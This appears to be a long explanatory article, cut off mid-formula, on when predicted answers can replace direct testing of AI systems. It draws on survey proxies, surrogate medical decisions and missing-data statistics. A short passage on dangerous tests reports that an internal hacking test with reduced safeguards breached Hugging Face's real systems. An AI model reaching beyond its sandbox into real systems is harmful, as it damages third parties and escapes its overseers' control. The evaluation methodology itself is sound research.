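# When predicted answers can replace direct evaluation of an AI system

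## What a predicted answer is and what it would replace

Evaluating an AI system usually means giving it questions or tasks and recording what it does. A predicted answer replaces one of those records. It is a statement of how the system would respond, or how well it would score, made without running the system on that question. The idea is older than AI. Survey organisations have long let one member of a household answer for another, and statisticians fill gaps in data with estimated values.

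Suppose an assessor must decide whether a bank may let an AI agent handle its customers' accounts. The assessor has 10,000 scenarios, each a short script in which a customer asks for something, sometimes something they aren't entitled to. The agent fails a scenario if it moves money or discloses data when it should have refused. The maximum acceptable failure rate is 1%, or 100 of the 10,000 scenarios, but the budget covers only 300 runs.

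Direct elicitation means running the agent on a scenario or asking the organisation that built it a question, and the result is a measured answer. The target is the system, person or organisation whose answers the assessor wants, which here is the agent. An item is one question, prompt or scenario, and a predictor is whatever produces the predicted answers. The assessor will have at most 300 measured answers and wants to know whether anything can replace the other 9,700.

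### Why assessors look for a substitute

The most obvious reason is cost. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of website tasks for AI agents, reports model fees of $166 to about $800 for a run of 300 tasks, the most the bank's assessor can afford. The fees depend on the model and the software that steers it. At those rates, one pass through 10,000 scenarios would cost about $5,500 to $27,000. One pass is also weak evidence, because an agent may handle a scenario well the first time and badly the second. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, at about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, and at roughly $320,000 for eight repeats of each. Longer tasks cost far more. In PaperBench, where an agent has to replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch, one attempt at a paper costs about $400 before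 grading.

Outside assessors are also limited by the developer, which decides what they can access and for how long. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often can only send prompts and read outputs, with limited technical information and days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research, a firm that tests AI systems for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Access is now widening, and on 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors for a first phase of "embedded" evaluations.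 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

Some tests are also dangerous to run. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that in July 2026 an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, for which the company had reduced its models' safeguards, ended in a breach of Hugging Face's real systems.

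### Predictors and judges

Several kinds of predictor are on offer:

- A person who knows the target can answer for it, as a proxy respondent does in a survey about a relative, or an employee does for a company.
- A statistical model can fill in missing answers from the pattern of those that did arrive, which statisticians call imputation.
- A language model can answer as a given person or group would, and is then a simulated respondent.
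- Source systems, meaning systems that somebody has already tested in full, can supply the basis for estimating a new system's results.
- An expert or a language model can read a description of the test and guess the score.
- The target can state in advance how it would behave, which is self-prediction.
- Deployment simulation replays earlier users' conversations to a new system, so it does run the system, though not on the conversations the system will meet after release.

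Grading differs from prediction, although assessors often use the same sort of language model for both. A language-model judge reads an answer that the target has already given and decides whether it is acceptable, whereas a predictor works without that answer. The judge may be wrong, but a person can read the same answer and overrule the judge.

Replacing the grader also saves less than replacing the run. In the coding-agent runs of *WebArena-Pro*, judging 300 tasks cost less than $4, while running them cost at least $166. A bank that replaced its human graders with a judge would save their wages but still pay for nearly all the computing. A few methods fall between the two. *EarlyEval* (2026) lets an agent begin a task, predicts from the early part of the run whether it will succeed, and then stops the run.

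### Four uses of a prediction

How good a predictor has to be depends on the decision. A bank choosing among three agents needs to know how they rank. An assessor applying a 1% limit needs an average rate. An engineer repairing the agent needs the answer to each item, to know which scenarios go wrong. A risk officer who fears one ruinous mistake needs the worst case, which may depend on a single scenario in 10,000.

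Suppose a predictor has covered three candidate agents, and somebody later pays for all 30,000 runs to check it. The figures are invented.

| Agent | Failures, measured | Failures, predicted | Ruinous failures, measured | Ruinous failures, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 400 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The predictor ranks the agents in the correct order, but its rates are five times too low. An assessor who trusted them would pass B at 0.4% and C at 0.8%, when their true rates are 2% and 4%. The predictions are also inadequate for the engineer, because a list of 80 scenarios cannot contain all 400 of C's failures. They would mislead the risk officer, because the only ruinous failure belongs to A, the agent the predictor ranks safest.

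Real predictors are also accurate enough for some uses and not others. *PACE* (2026) forecasts a model's scores on four expensive agent benchmarks for less than 1% of the cost of running them. It orders about 85% of model pairs correctly, and its scores are off by just under 4% on average. That is accurate enough to make a shortlist but not to check a limit of 1%. The early stopping in *EarlyEval* shifts success rates by only one or two percentage points, but the shift is systematic, and the paper recommends full runs for any headline score. A team comparing this week's version of an agent with last week's can accept this shift, but the bank can't, because the shift is as large as its limit.

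A ranking of models is also the easiest result to obtain with less testing. Hugging Face describes work on older question-and-answer benchmarks in which researchers cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking. For agents, the comparable reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

### Measuring the error

Bias is the average of predicted minus measured values, keeping the sign of each error. For the three agents the errors are −0.4, −1.6 and −3.2 percentage points, so the bias is about −1.7, and the predictions make the agents look safer than they are. Mean absolute error drops the signs before averaging. Here it is also about 1.7, because every error is negative. The two measures differ in size when some errors are positive and others negative. For example, a predictor that is 3 points too high for one agent and 3 too low for another has a bias of zero and a mean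 absolute error of 3.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman's version, often used for leaderboards, compares only the ranks. Each predicted figure for the three agents is exactly a fifth of the measured one, so their correlation is 1. The same mismatch occurs in medicine when one human rater always scores lower than another but ranks the images similarly. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, call this consistency and distinguish it from agreement in the scores themselves, which is needed when predictions are checked against a limit.

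Calibration and the Brier score apply when the predictor gives a probability for each item. A predictor is well calibrated if the system fails about 10% of the items to which the predictor gives a 10% chance of failure, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.2 scores 0.64 if the system fails and 0.04 if it passes, and always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25. Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026* uses this score for programs that forecast single answers without running the system. Each program forecasts first with none of the system's real results on the benchmark, then with 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of them.

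When failures are rare, a predictor can score well on these measures without identifying any of them. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 scenarios end in failure. A predictor that gives every scenario a 1% chance of failure is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.0099, but the engineer cannot use it to find the failing scenarios. A predictor that flags 100 scenarios as failures, all wrongly, gets the average failure rate exactly right and is correct on 98% of scenarios.

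A confidence interval deals with a different source of error, the luck of the sample. A 95% interval comes from a method that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true rate 95% of the time. If 300 random runs turn up 3 failures, the measured rate p is 1%, and the textbook formula, with n for the number of runs, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives −0.1% to 2.1%, and no failure rate can be negative. With no failures at all it gives 0% to 0%, as if 300 clean runs proved the agent perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests whose true rates they knew, and found that with 100 items the textbook 95% interval caught the truth only 92.5% of the time. For tests of up to a few hundred items they recommend a Bayesian interval or Wilson's, which with z = 1.96 is

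(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With 300 runs, three failures give an interval of 0.3% to 2.9%, and no failures give 0% to 1.3%. Even with no failures, the upper end is above the bank's limit. The 9,700 predicted answers are attractive for this reason, but counting them as measured would be a mistake. Agent B's 40 predicted failures in 10,000 would give an interval of 0.29% to 0.54%, when its true failure rate is 2%.

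The assessor also has to say which rate the limit refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions. Uncertainty intervals for the second are wider because they also account for the choice of questions. If the 1% limit is meant to apply to future customers, some doubt would remain even after 10,000 real runs.

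### Forecasts that replace nothing

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Alan Chan uses prediction for a different purpose, which is to check how well a developer can foresee a system's behaviour. In what he calls a prediction evaluation, the developer forecasts the results of a set of tests, and then somebody runs the tests anyway. Users will soon put a new system into situations that no test covered, and a developer who cannot predict the results of a fresh test probably cannot predict how the system will behave in those situations either.

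Chan's example is a regulator that licenses high-risk models. The developer submits a model along with its own test results. The regulator then builds more tests of the same kind, with more varied inputs, and describes them in detail to the developer. It supervises the developer so that nobody can secretly run the tests. For each test, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed, and the regulator compares these predictions with what the model does. If the developer gets only close to 50% of them right, the regulator might ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

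That 50% mark makes sense only where success and failure are about equally common. If the true failure rate is 1%, a developer facing the bank's scenarios could forecast "no failure" 300 times and expect to be right about 297 times. Chan's other suggestion works better here, which is to compare the developer with a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and how much computing was used to train it.

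Chan also wants regulators to consider the direction of forecasting errors. A developer who underestimates what a model can do, or overestimates its safety, may release something harmful. But a regulator who punished only that mistake would encourage developers to exaggerate every capability. Chan therefore proposes also grading the reasoning behind the forecasts, or penalising developers who repeatedly overestimate.

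In an early version of the idea, the online post *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* suggests that developers might have to pass such a test at regular checkpoints to continue training. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI tests, has a much milder version in which evaluators register the performance they expect before the run and explain how that expectation will constrain how they interpret the results.

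Chan is unsure that the exercise is worth the trouble. A developer with doubts could run more tests instead of forecasting, and if everyone forecasts about equally badly, there is little point in comparing developers. The bank's assessor would still have to run all 300 scenarios. If the 300 are drawn at random, they form an audit sample, a set of items with both predicted and measured answers, and so give some evidence about the developer's forecasts for the other 9,700. They give much less evidence about forecasts of behaviour that nobody can safely test, because skill at forecasting ordinary account requests may not carry over to it.

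## What happens when one person answers for another

Health researchers have long relied on predicted answers. Many of the people they want to survey are too ill to respond, so they ask someone close to the person instead. These proxy respondents supply 10% to 30% of the answers in the main surveys of Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for elderly and disabled people, according to *Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes* (Li, Harris and Lu, 2015).

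Wolinsky, Ayres and colleagues (2016), in *A pilot study among older adults*, give three reasons for accepting proxy answers. A survey that left out everyone too ill to respond would make the population look healthier than it is. Interviewing one person about a whole household costs less than interviewing several. The proxy sometimes knows more than the person they answer for. When the same research group compared survey answers with Medicare claims, sons and daughters reported an elderly parent's use of health services more accurately than the parents did, apparently because the parents' memories were declining.

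### Two ways to check a proxy

In a paired design, both people answer, and the researcher compares their answers one by one. Wolinsky and colleagues interviewed 28 married couples in Iowa, with an average age of 75. Each spouse answered a health survey alone with the interviewer, took a ten-minute break and then answered it again for the other spouse. A software fault lost three couples' answers about each other, which left 25 couples.

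This design shows the size and direction of every disagreement, but not which spouse is right. Its main weakness is that it includes only people who can answer for themselves, so it tests proxies only for people who don't need them. *Assessing the proxy response bias of EQ–5D-3 L in general population* (Liang, Che and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection to most earlier work on the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety.

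A matched comparison uses the proxies that a survey actually used. For each person with a proxy, the researcher finds a similar person who answered in person. The usual tool is a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that someone of a given age, education, state of health and so on would have a proxy. The researcher matches people with nearly equal scores and attributes any remaining difference in their answers to the proxies. But nobody in the data has both a proxy's answer and their own, so the researcher can't identify individual mistakes. And if the people with proxies are sicker in some way that the score leaves out, a true difference in health will look like proxy error.

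Li and colleagues applied this method to Medicare survey data from 2006 to 2011, with 76,115 self-reports and 8,822 proxy reports, each covering one person in one year. Before matching, proxies reported difficulty managing money 8.2 times as often as people answering for themselves. Matching on age, income, dementia, other illnesses and several more characteristics produced 7,780 pairs, and the ratio fell to 3.8. Much of the original gap therefore came from differences between the people rather than from who answered. Some results after matching were as follows.

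| Difficulty or problem | Self-reports | Proxy reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing money | 14.1% | 54.1% | 3.83 |
| Using the telephone | 8.7% | 32.0% | 3.70 |
| Making decisions | 13.8% | 39.3% | 2.85 |
| Using the toilet | 6.5% | 17.7% | 2.73 |
| Walking two or three blocks | 56.6% | 61.6% | 1.09 |
| Depression | 65.8% | 67.9% | 1.03 |
| Seeing | 34.4% | 34.9% | 1.01 |

Li and colleagues think proxies tend to assume that an elderly or disabled person has a limitation unless they know otherwise. This would make the bias large for private matters, like using the toilet, and complex ones, like managing money, but small for things anyone can see, like walking. It doesn't explain telephone use well, since that is neither private nor very complex. Another explanation is that people who cannot handle money, telephones or decisions also cannot handle a survey interview, and so have proxies.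 A dementia diagnosis in an insurance record is only a rough guide to how impaired they are, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed differences in impairment.

The Iowa couples gave a very different result on money, with answers that agreed 96% of the time, one of the highest figures in the survey. But most of them were college graduates who scored above national norms on a memory and reasoning test, and few had any trouble with money. So neither study shows how accurate proxies are for people who actually struggle with it.

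The Chinese data that Liang and colleagues used came from a 2013 household survey in Shaanxi province, in which proxies answered for 19.9% of 44,134 people. Most of these people were students and workers who were out when the interviewer called, and as a group they were younger and healthier than those who answered in person. On a 0 to 100 scale of overall health, the proxies' average was 0.7 points higher than the self-reported average. After Liang and colleagues matched 8,190 proxy reports with 14,092 self-reports, the proxies' average was 0.8 points lower. The proxies' pessimism didn't show in the first comparison because the people they answered for were healthier.

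The matched proxies also reported more problems on all five parts of the questionnaire. Compared with self-reports, their odds of reporting a problem (the share with one divided by the share without) were 2.13 times as high for self-care, 1.79 for usual activities, 1.52 for mobility, 1.35 for anxiety or depression and 1.11 for pain. The absolute gaps were small because most people in the survey were well. For example, proxies reported a self-care problem for 7.6% of people, while 3.7% of people who answered for themselves reported one.

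### Which questions proxies answer well

The Iowa couples did best on events that are rare and hard to forget. Their answers matched every time on whether one of them had had cataract surgery, and 98% of the time on joint replacement, stroke and heart failure. They did badly on judgements. When they rated each other's health on a five-step scale from excellent to poor, they matched the other's own rating 56% of the time. When they rated each other's memory, they matched only 33% of the time.

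Some factual questions were still hard, however. When asked how many times their partner had visited a doctor in the past two years, only 15% of spouses gave the same number as their partner, and 57.5% came within two visits. Doctor visits are observable, but people who average eight in two years don't remember each one, and their spouses may not have been there.

Questions about feelings are even harder to answer for someone else. *Examining the face validity of the EQ-HWB-9 in dementia* (2026) reports that family carers described questions about pain, sadness and anxiety as extremely challenging, especially when the person could no longer communicate. *Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)* (2017) reports that care workers answering a social care questionnaire hesitated more over whether a person felt safe than over whether the person was safe.

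Yet the Medicare proxies showed almost no bias on depression, and in Shaanxi the bias was smaller for pain and anxiety than for self-care. Liang and colleagues note that this contradicts earlier paired studies, which found better agreement on physical questions. They suggest that relatives exaggerate how much help a person needs because they provide it. The two kinds of study can also differ because paired studies count individual disagreements, whereas a matched comparison measures only what is left after errors in opposite directions cancel.

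Reports about eyesight show how much proxies' errors can cancel out in an average. The Medicare proxies reported trouble with seeing almost exactly as often as people did for themselves. In Iowa, only 27% of spouses rated their partner's vision the same as the partner did, while 35% rated it worse and 37.5% better. A five-step rating is harder to match than a yes or no, but the Iowa errors would nearly cancel out in an average. Errors can also run in both directions when proxies are pessimistic overall. Zini and Banfi (2021), in *A Narrative Literature Review of Bias in Collecting Patient Reported Outcomes Measures*, describe work by Lapin and colleagues in which carers gave worse scores than patients on average, but 16% to 24% of them gave better ones.

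### "What would she say?" and "What do you think?"

A carer asked about a patient's quality of life can give the answer she thinks the patient would give, or she can give her own opinion. In 2005 the health researchers Pickard and Knight named the first the proxy-patient perspective and the second the proxy-proxy perspective. They called the difference between the carer's two answers the intra-proxy gap, and the difference between the patient's answer and the carer's the inter-rater gap.

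Changing the instructions can easily produce an intra-proxy gap. Egan (2019), in *Do Intra-Proxy Gaps Emerge When Family Caregivers Assess QOL from Different Perspectives?*, gave the same questionnaire twice to 36 relatives of people with dementia, first without instructions and then asking them to answer as they thought the patient would. Their answers differed on 11 of 13 topics, and on all 11 they rated the patient's quality of life higher when answering as the patient.

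Engel, Sokolova and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives*, combined 96 dementia studies to see which perspective comes closer to the patient's own rating. They measured the gap between proxy and patient ratings in standard deviations so that they could compare different questionnaires. The gap was 0.53 when proxies gave their own view and 0.25 when they answered as the patient would. Most of this comparison is between studies with different patients, but two studies asked the same carers both ways and also found a smaller gap when carers answered as the patient. In one of them, by Bosboom and colleagues, patients rated their quality of life at 34.7 points on average. Carers rated it at 32.1 when answering as the patient and 29.5 when giving their own view.

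Asking carers to answer from the patient's viewpoint instead of their own reduces the bias much more than it improves individual predictions. In the few studies that measured agreement person by person, Engel and colleagues found poor agreement with both wordings. It was 0.36 for the patient's viewpoint and 0.26 for the carer's own, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A doctor may want to know both perspectives, since relatives often compare the patient with her past self, while people with dementia tend to compare themselves with their peers. But it is a mistake to collect one perspective and report it as the other. *Informal carers' perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies* (2026) notes that US and European drug regulators often assume that a proxy answers as the patient would. In 79% of the results that Engel and colleagues collected, the proxies had given their own view.

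### Predicting a patient's choice of treatment

When a patient is unconscious, US doctors usually ask a relative or a person the patient has named to make the choice she would have made. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by Shalowitz and colleagues, reviews 16 studies of these predictions. Researchers gave patients hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma after a stroke, and asked whether they would want resuscitation or other treatments. They then asked each surrogate to predict the patient's answers. Across 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and those who had discussed the patient's wishes with her did no better than those who hadn't.

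Whether 68% is good depends on how often patients give the same answer. In one scenario from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and their surrogates predicted 96% of the choices correctly. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who guessed "yes" every time would have been right in 97.5% of cases. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who refused. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

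Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, compared surrogates' predictions with those of a rule that ignores the individual patient. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that she will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will otherwise refuse it. The researchers based the rule on surveys of what most Americans want. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% on the same scenarios, which were easier than those in the full review.

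More recent attempts use data about the person. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models, trained on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing, that predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best model was right 70.6% of the time. All three, including one that used only demographic data, were more accurate than the participants' own partners.

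*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) proposes another approach, a predictor built for one patient, which could use a language model to draw on what she has written. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) objects that imitating how somebody writes is different from predicting her medical choices. The imitation can be trusted if her records already contain relevant evidence, such as remarks about risk or religious belief. Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide* describes the work of a University of Washington researcher who hopes to predict patients' preferences correctly about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives already do.

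### The people nobody can ask

That researcher can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it, so the test leaves out the patients who die, for whom the prediction mattered most. Shalowitz and colleagues had a similar problem, because no one can find out what an unconscious patient wants at that moment. They suspect that 68% is too high for real cases, because relatives at a bedside are frightened and grieving and may understand the medical facts less well than volunteers reading a scenario.

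Every paired study has this selection problem. Proxies are needed for people who cannot answer, but the studies can measure agreement only for people who can, and that agreement may not carry over. The dementia studies give some reason to think it doesn't. When proxies gave their own view, Engel and colleagues found a gap between proxy and patient answers of 0.39 standard deviations for mild dementia, 0.74 for moderate and 1.28 for severe. The last figure comes from only four results, and part of the increase may come from patients who no longer understand the questions. There are too few results to tell whether the gap grows similarly when proxies answer as the patient would.

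The reason an answer is missing affects how serious the problem is. An interviewer in Shaanxi could go back in the evening, question a random sample of the people who had been out and compare their answers with the proxies', but nobody can do that for patients in a coma. If the patients' answers would differ from those of otherwise similar people who can respond, the data are missing not at random, and matching cannot correct for that.

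Lopez, Tinella and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the reliability of proxy respondents in behavioural assessments*, looked for a way to judge a proxy without the target's answers. They mixed questions about visible behaviour with questions about thoughts and other hidden matters, expecting a reliable proxy to admit ignorance more often about the hidden ones. Proxies did say "I don't know" more often about hidden matters, and less often about the parent they claimed to know better. But how often a proxy admits ignorance is weak evidence of accuracy. According to research reviewed in *I Wish I Knew* (2025), talking about end-of-life wishes makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know, but may not make their predictions more accurate.

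### Which lessons carry over to AI systems

For the bank's assessor, the closest equivalent to a spouse is an engineer who has worked with the agent for months. The research on wording suggests asking her "Will the agent make this transfer?" rather than "Is the agent careful with money?", because the second question invites her own opinion. Because failures are rare, the assessor should judge her by how many failures she can identify rather than by her overall accuracy. She may well remember a failure that emptied a customer's account but have little idea how many minor ones there were, much as the Iowa spouses remembered operations but lost count of doctor's visits.

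The pessimism of human proxies probably doesn't carry over to predictions about AI systems. It likely comes from assumptions about old age and the strain of caring for somebody, while an engineer who wants her product approved has reason to be too optimistic. Familiarity may also help less, because a software update can change an agent overnight, while the Iowa couples had been married for 46 years on average. On the other hand, the bank needs to know only what the agent does, which it can read in a log, whereas quality of life depends on how the person herself sees it.

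The selection problem is also easier to solve for AI systems when the only obstacle is cost, because the scenarios left out of a random audit sample differ from those in it only by chance. If the bank leaves out scenarios because they are too dangerous to run, the assessor faces the same problem as the doctors.

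## When missing answers can validly be filled in

In statistical terms, a scenario that nobody has run is a missing answer. Statisticians have spent fifty years working out when observed answers can stand in for missing ones. This depends mostly on why the answers are missing, and an assessor who misjudges the reason can't fix the mistake by using a better model.

Suppose an assessor has 1,000 scenarios, runs 400 of them, and sees the agent fail 8, or 2%. Whether the assessor can assume a 2% failure rate on the other 600 depends on why those 400 ran and the others did not.

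### Three kinds of missing answer

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three kinds. Van Buuren illustrates them with a weighing scale in *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of his online textbook.

Answers are missing completely at random if every answer has the same chance of being missing, as when a weighing scale's batteries run out. An assessor who picks 400 of the 1,000 scenarios at random makes the other 600 answers missing in this way on purpose. The 400 are a fair sample, so the assessor loses only precision.

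"Missing at random" is a confusing name for a weaker condition, in which the chance that an answer is missing differs only between groups that the records identify. A scale may fail more often on a soft surface, but the missing weights can be filled in validly if someone recorded the surface. Suppose an assessor runs 300 of 500 short scenarios and 100 of 500 long ones, chosen at random within each group. The agent fails 3 short scenarios and 5 long ones. That is still 8 failures in 400 runs, or 2%, but long scenarios are underrepresented. Filling in each group at its own failure rate, 1% for short and 5% for long, gives 5 + 25 = 30 failures in all 1,000 scenarios, or 3%.

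Answers are "missing not at random" if the chance that an answer is missing depends on the answer itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. For example, a scale might fail more often when weighing heavy objects. In an AI test, an agent that gets stuck may repeat one step until the testing software reaches its time limit and discards the run, so failures are missing from the results more often than successes.

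The observed data can show that answers are not missing completely at random. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks 18 language models by how repetitive their writing is, lacks 232 outputs (1.15% of the total). Of these, 140 belong to Muse Spark 1.1 and 77 to GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas chance would have spread them across the models. All of Luna's missing outputs are workplace chats, and it has no output for six of the 27 chat scenarios. When *SlopBench* rescored the models on only the scenarios that all 18 had completed, seven models in the middle of the ranking changed position, while the top and bottom stayed the same.

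No such check can show whether Luna's missing chats were more repetitive than the ones that survived. To tell whether answers are missing at random, the assessor would have to compare the missing answers with the observed ones. The economist Charles Manski therefore calls the missing-at-random assumption "non-refutable" in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003). An assessor who chose the scenarios at random can still rely on the assumption, because she knows why the answers are missing.

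### Why the best guess is a bad filler

Each of the 600 untested scenarios has an estimated 2% chance of failure, so the most likely answer for each one is a pass. If the assessor fills in 600 passes and the 2% estimate is right, about 98% of these guesses are correct. But they leave out the roughly 12 failures expected among the 600 scenarios. The calculated overall failure rate therefore drops to 8 in 1,000, or 0.8%, when it should be about 2%, and the agent appears to meet the bank's 1% limit.

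Filling in missing numerical scores may keep the average accurate but distort other results. Van Buuren's *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions* uses a set of daily ozone readings, 24% of which are missing. Filling every gap with the average reading reduces the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the readings vary, from 33 to 28.7, and weakens the correlation between ozone and sunlight from 0.35 to 0.30. Predicting each missing reading from that day's sunlight instead raises the correlation to 0.39, because the predicted values all lie exactly on a line. Van Buuren calls this method "probably the most dangerous" of the quick fixes he reviews, since it makes relationships look stronger than they are. If an assessor predicted missing scores from the length of each scenario, her estimate of how strongly performance depends on length would partly reflect the assumption she used to fill the gaps.

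The remedy is to add random noise to each prediction, in proportion to how far the model's predictions usually miss, although this makes the individual predictions less accurate. Van Buuren's *2.6 Imputation is not prediction* compares predictions with and without noise in a simulation of 1,000 runs, using known values that were hidden. The typical error was 0.725 without noise and 1.025 with it, but leaving out the noise gives biased estimates and confidence intervals that are too short. So an assessor can't choose a method for filling in missing answers by hiding some measured answers and checking which method predicts them best.

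Conversely, a method that estimates averages well may predict individual cases poorly. Mercaldo and Blume (2017), in *Missing Data and Prediction*, studied forecasts for patients whose records lack some measurements. They fitted a separate model to each pattern of missing measurements. These models generally forecast better than multiple imputation, the standard method for estimating averages. Multiple imputation performed comparably only when the measurements were missing at random. The engineer who has to repair particular scenarios and the assessor who needs a failure rate may therefore need different methods, even if they start from the same 400 runs.

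### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation fills each gap several times over, with different plausible values, so that the doubt about the missing answers carries through to the result. van Buuren's *1.4 Multiple imputation in a nutshell* describes three steps, shown here for 400 scenarios that the assessor picked by lot:

1. Make m copies of the full table of 1,000 scenarios. The 400 measured answers are the same in every copy, and the other 600 are random draws. Because the 2% is itself only an estimate, each copy first draws its own plausible failure rate. One copy might draw 1.6% and get 9 failures among the 600, while another draws 2.7% and gets 17.
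2. Analyse each copy as if it were complete. These two copies have overall failure rates of 1.7% and 2.5%.
3. Average the m results, and combine their uncertainty with Rubin's rule:

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

T is the total variance of the averaged result, and its square root is the standard error. W, the variance within copies, is the ordinary sampling variance the assessor would calculate for each copy if all its answers were real, averaged over the copies. B, the variance between the copies' results, reflects doubt about what to fill in. The extra B/m is needed because m copies give only an approximate average. van Buuren, in *2.3 Why and when multiple imputation works*, notes that leaving it out makes intervals too short when m is small. Analysts traditionally made 3, 5 or 10 copies, but current advice is closer to 50.

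For the 1,000 scenarios, W is 0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000, or 0.0000196. B should be about 0.0000294, of which 0.0000176 comes from uncertainty about the failure rate and 0.0000118 from random variation in the draws. With 50 copies, T is about 0.0000496, and the standard error is 0.70 percentage points. An assessor who filled the gaps once and counted all 1,000 answers as real would have reported a standard error of 0.44 percentage points.

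The 400 real runs alone also have a standard error of 0.70 points, so filling in 600 answers added no information, because every filled-in answer came from the same 8 failures. Multiple imputation improves on the real runs only when the records contain information that helps predict the missing answers. Van Buuren gives the example of a disability survey in which someone says he can walk but skips the question about getting up from a chair. He can almost certainly get up, so nearly every copy has the same answer and B is small. Similarly, if many scenarios differ only in the customer's name, the agent's result on one may predict its result on the next nearly as well. Matrix completion applies a similar idea to a whole table of systems and tests.

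The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 scenarios are a sample of what customers might ask. If the assessor cares only about these 1,000, a complete table would leave nothing to estimate, so W no longer applies and the standard error is 0.55 points.

### Why AI tests go missing

Standard multiple imputation assumes that answers are missing at random. One good reason to doubt this for AI tests is cost. Long tasks cost more to run, so they may be skipped more often, and they also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If an agent makes a serious mistake at one step in 1,000, independently of what came before, it will fail about 2% of scenarios with 20 steps and 10% of those with 105.

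Now suppose the assessor ran the 400 cheap scenarios, of which the agent failed 8, or 2%, and skipped the 600 costly ones. If she assumes the same rate for the costly ones, she reports an overall failure rate of 2%. But if the agent would fail 10% of the costly ones, or 60, the true overall rate is (8 + 60) / 1,000, or 6.8%.

Recording the length of each scenario doesn't solve this. When the assessor ran 100 of the 500 long scenarios, she could use the failures among them to estimate the results of the other 400. Here she has run no long scenarios, so she can only extrapolate from the short ones. The answers might still count as missing at random by Rubin's definition, since length fully explains which ones are missing, but that only helps if every group contains some measured answers.

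When evaluators skip a scenario because it is too dangerous, the reason for the gap is more directly related to the missing result. They usually suspect that the agent would do something harmful in the scenario, which is already a prediction of the answer.

Results can also be missing because researchers choose which datasets to report in each paper. For this reason, Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, describes public tables of models and benchmarks as missing not at random. Results from a second party could show what the first left out, but they are rare. In the public record that *Evaluation Cards* analyses, 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party.

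Some gaps seem less worrying because they come from faults in the test setup rather than in the model. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, and OpenAI left out 23 of them when it reported a score for GPT-4.1 because their solutions could not run on its infrastructure. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports similar trouble with 16 problems, with causes such as tests that need network access. If an organisation leaves out the same problems for every model, its comparisons between those models should be fairly safe.

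Comparisons between organisations are less reliable because each may drop different problems. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5's score covers 477 problems and Claude Sonnet 3.7's covers 489. OpenAI also calculated GPT-4.1's score with the 23 missing problems counted as failures, which lowered it from 54.6% to 52.1%. The same calculation would lower the 74.9% in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* to about 71.5%.

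### Bounds without assumptions

Counting every missing problem as a failure gives the most pessimistic result that the data allow, and counting every one as a success gives the most optimistic. Manski's bounds are the range between the two. If the assessor ran a share r of the scenarios and the agent failed a share p of those, the overall failure rate lies between

p × r and p × r + (1 − r)

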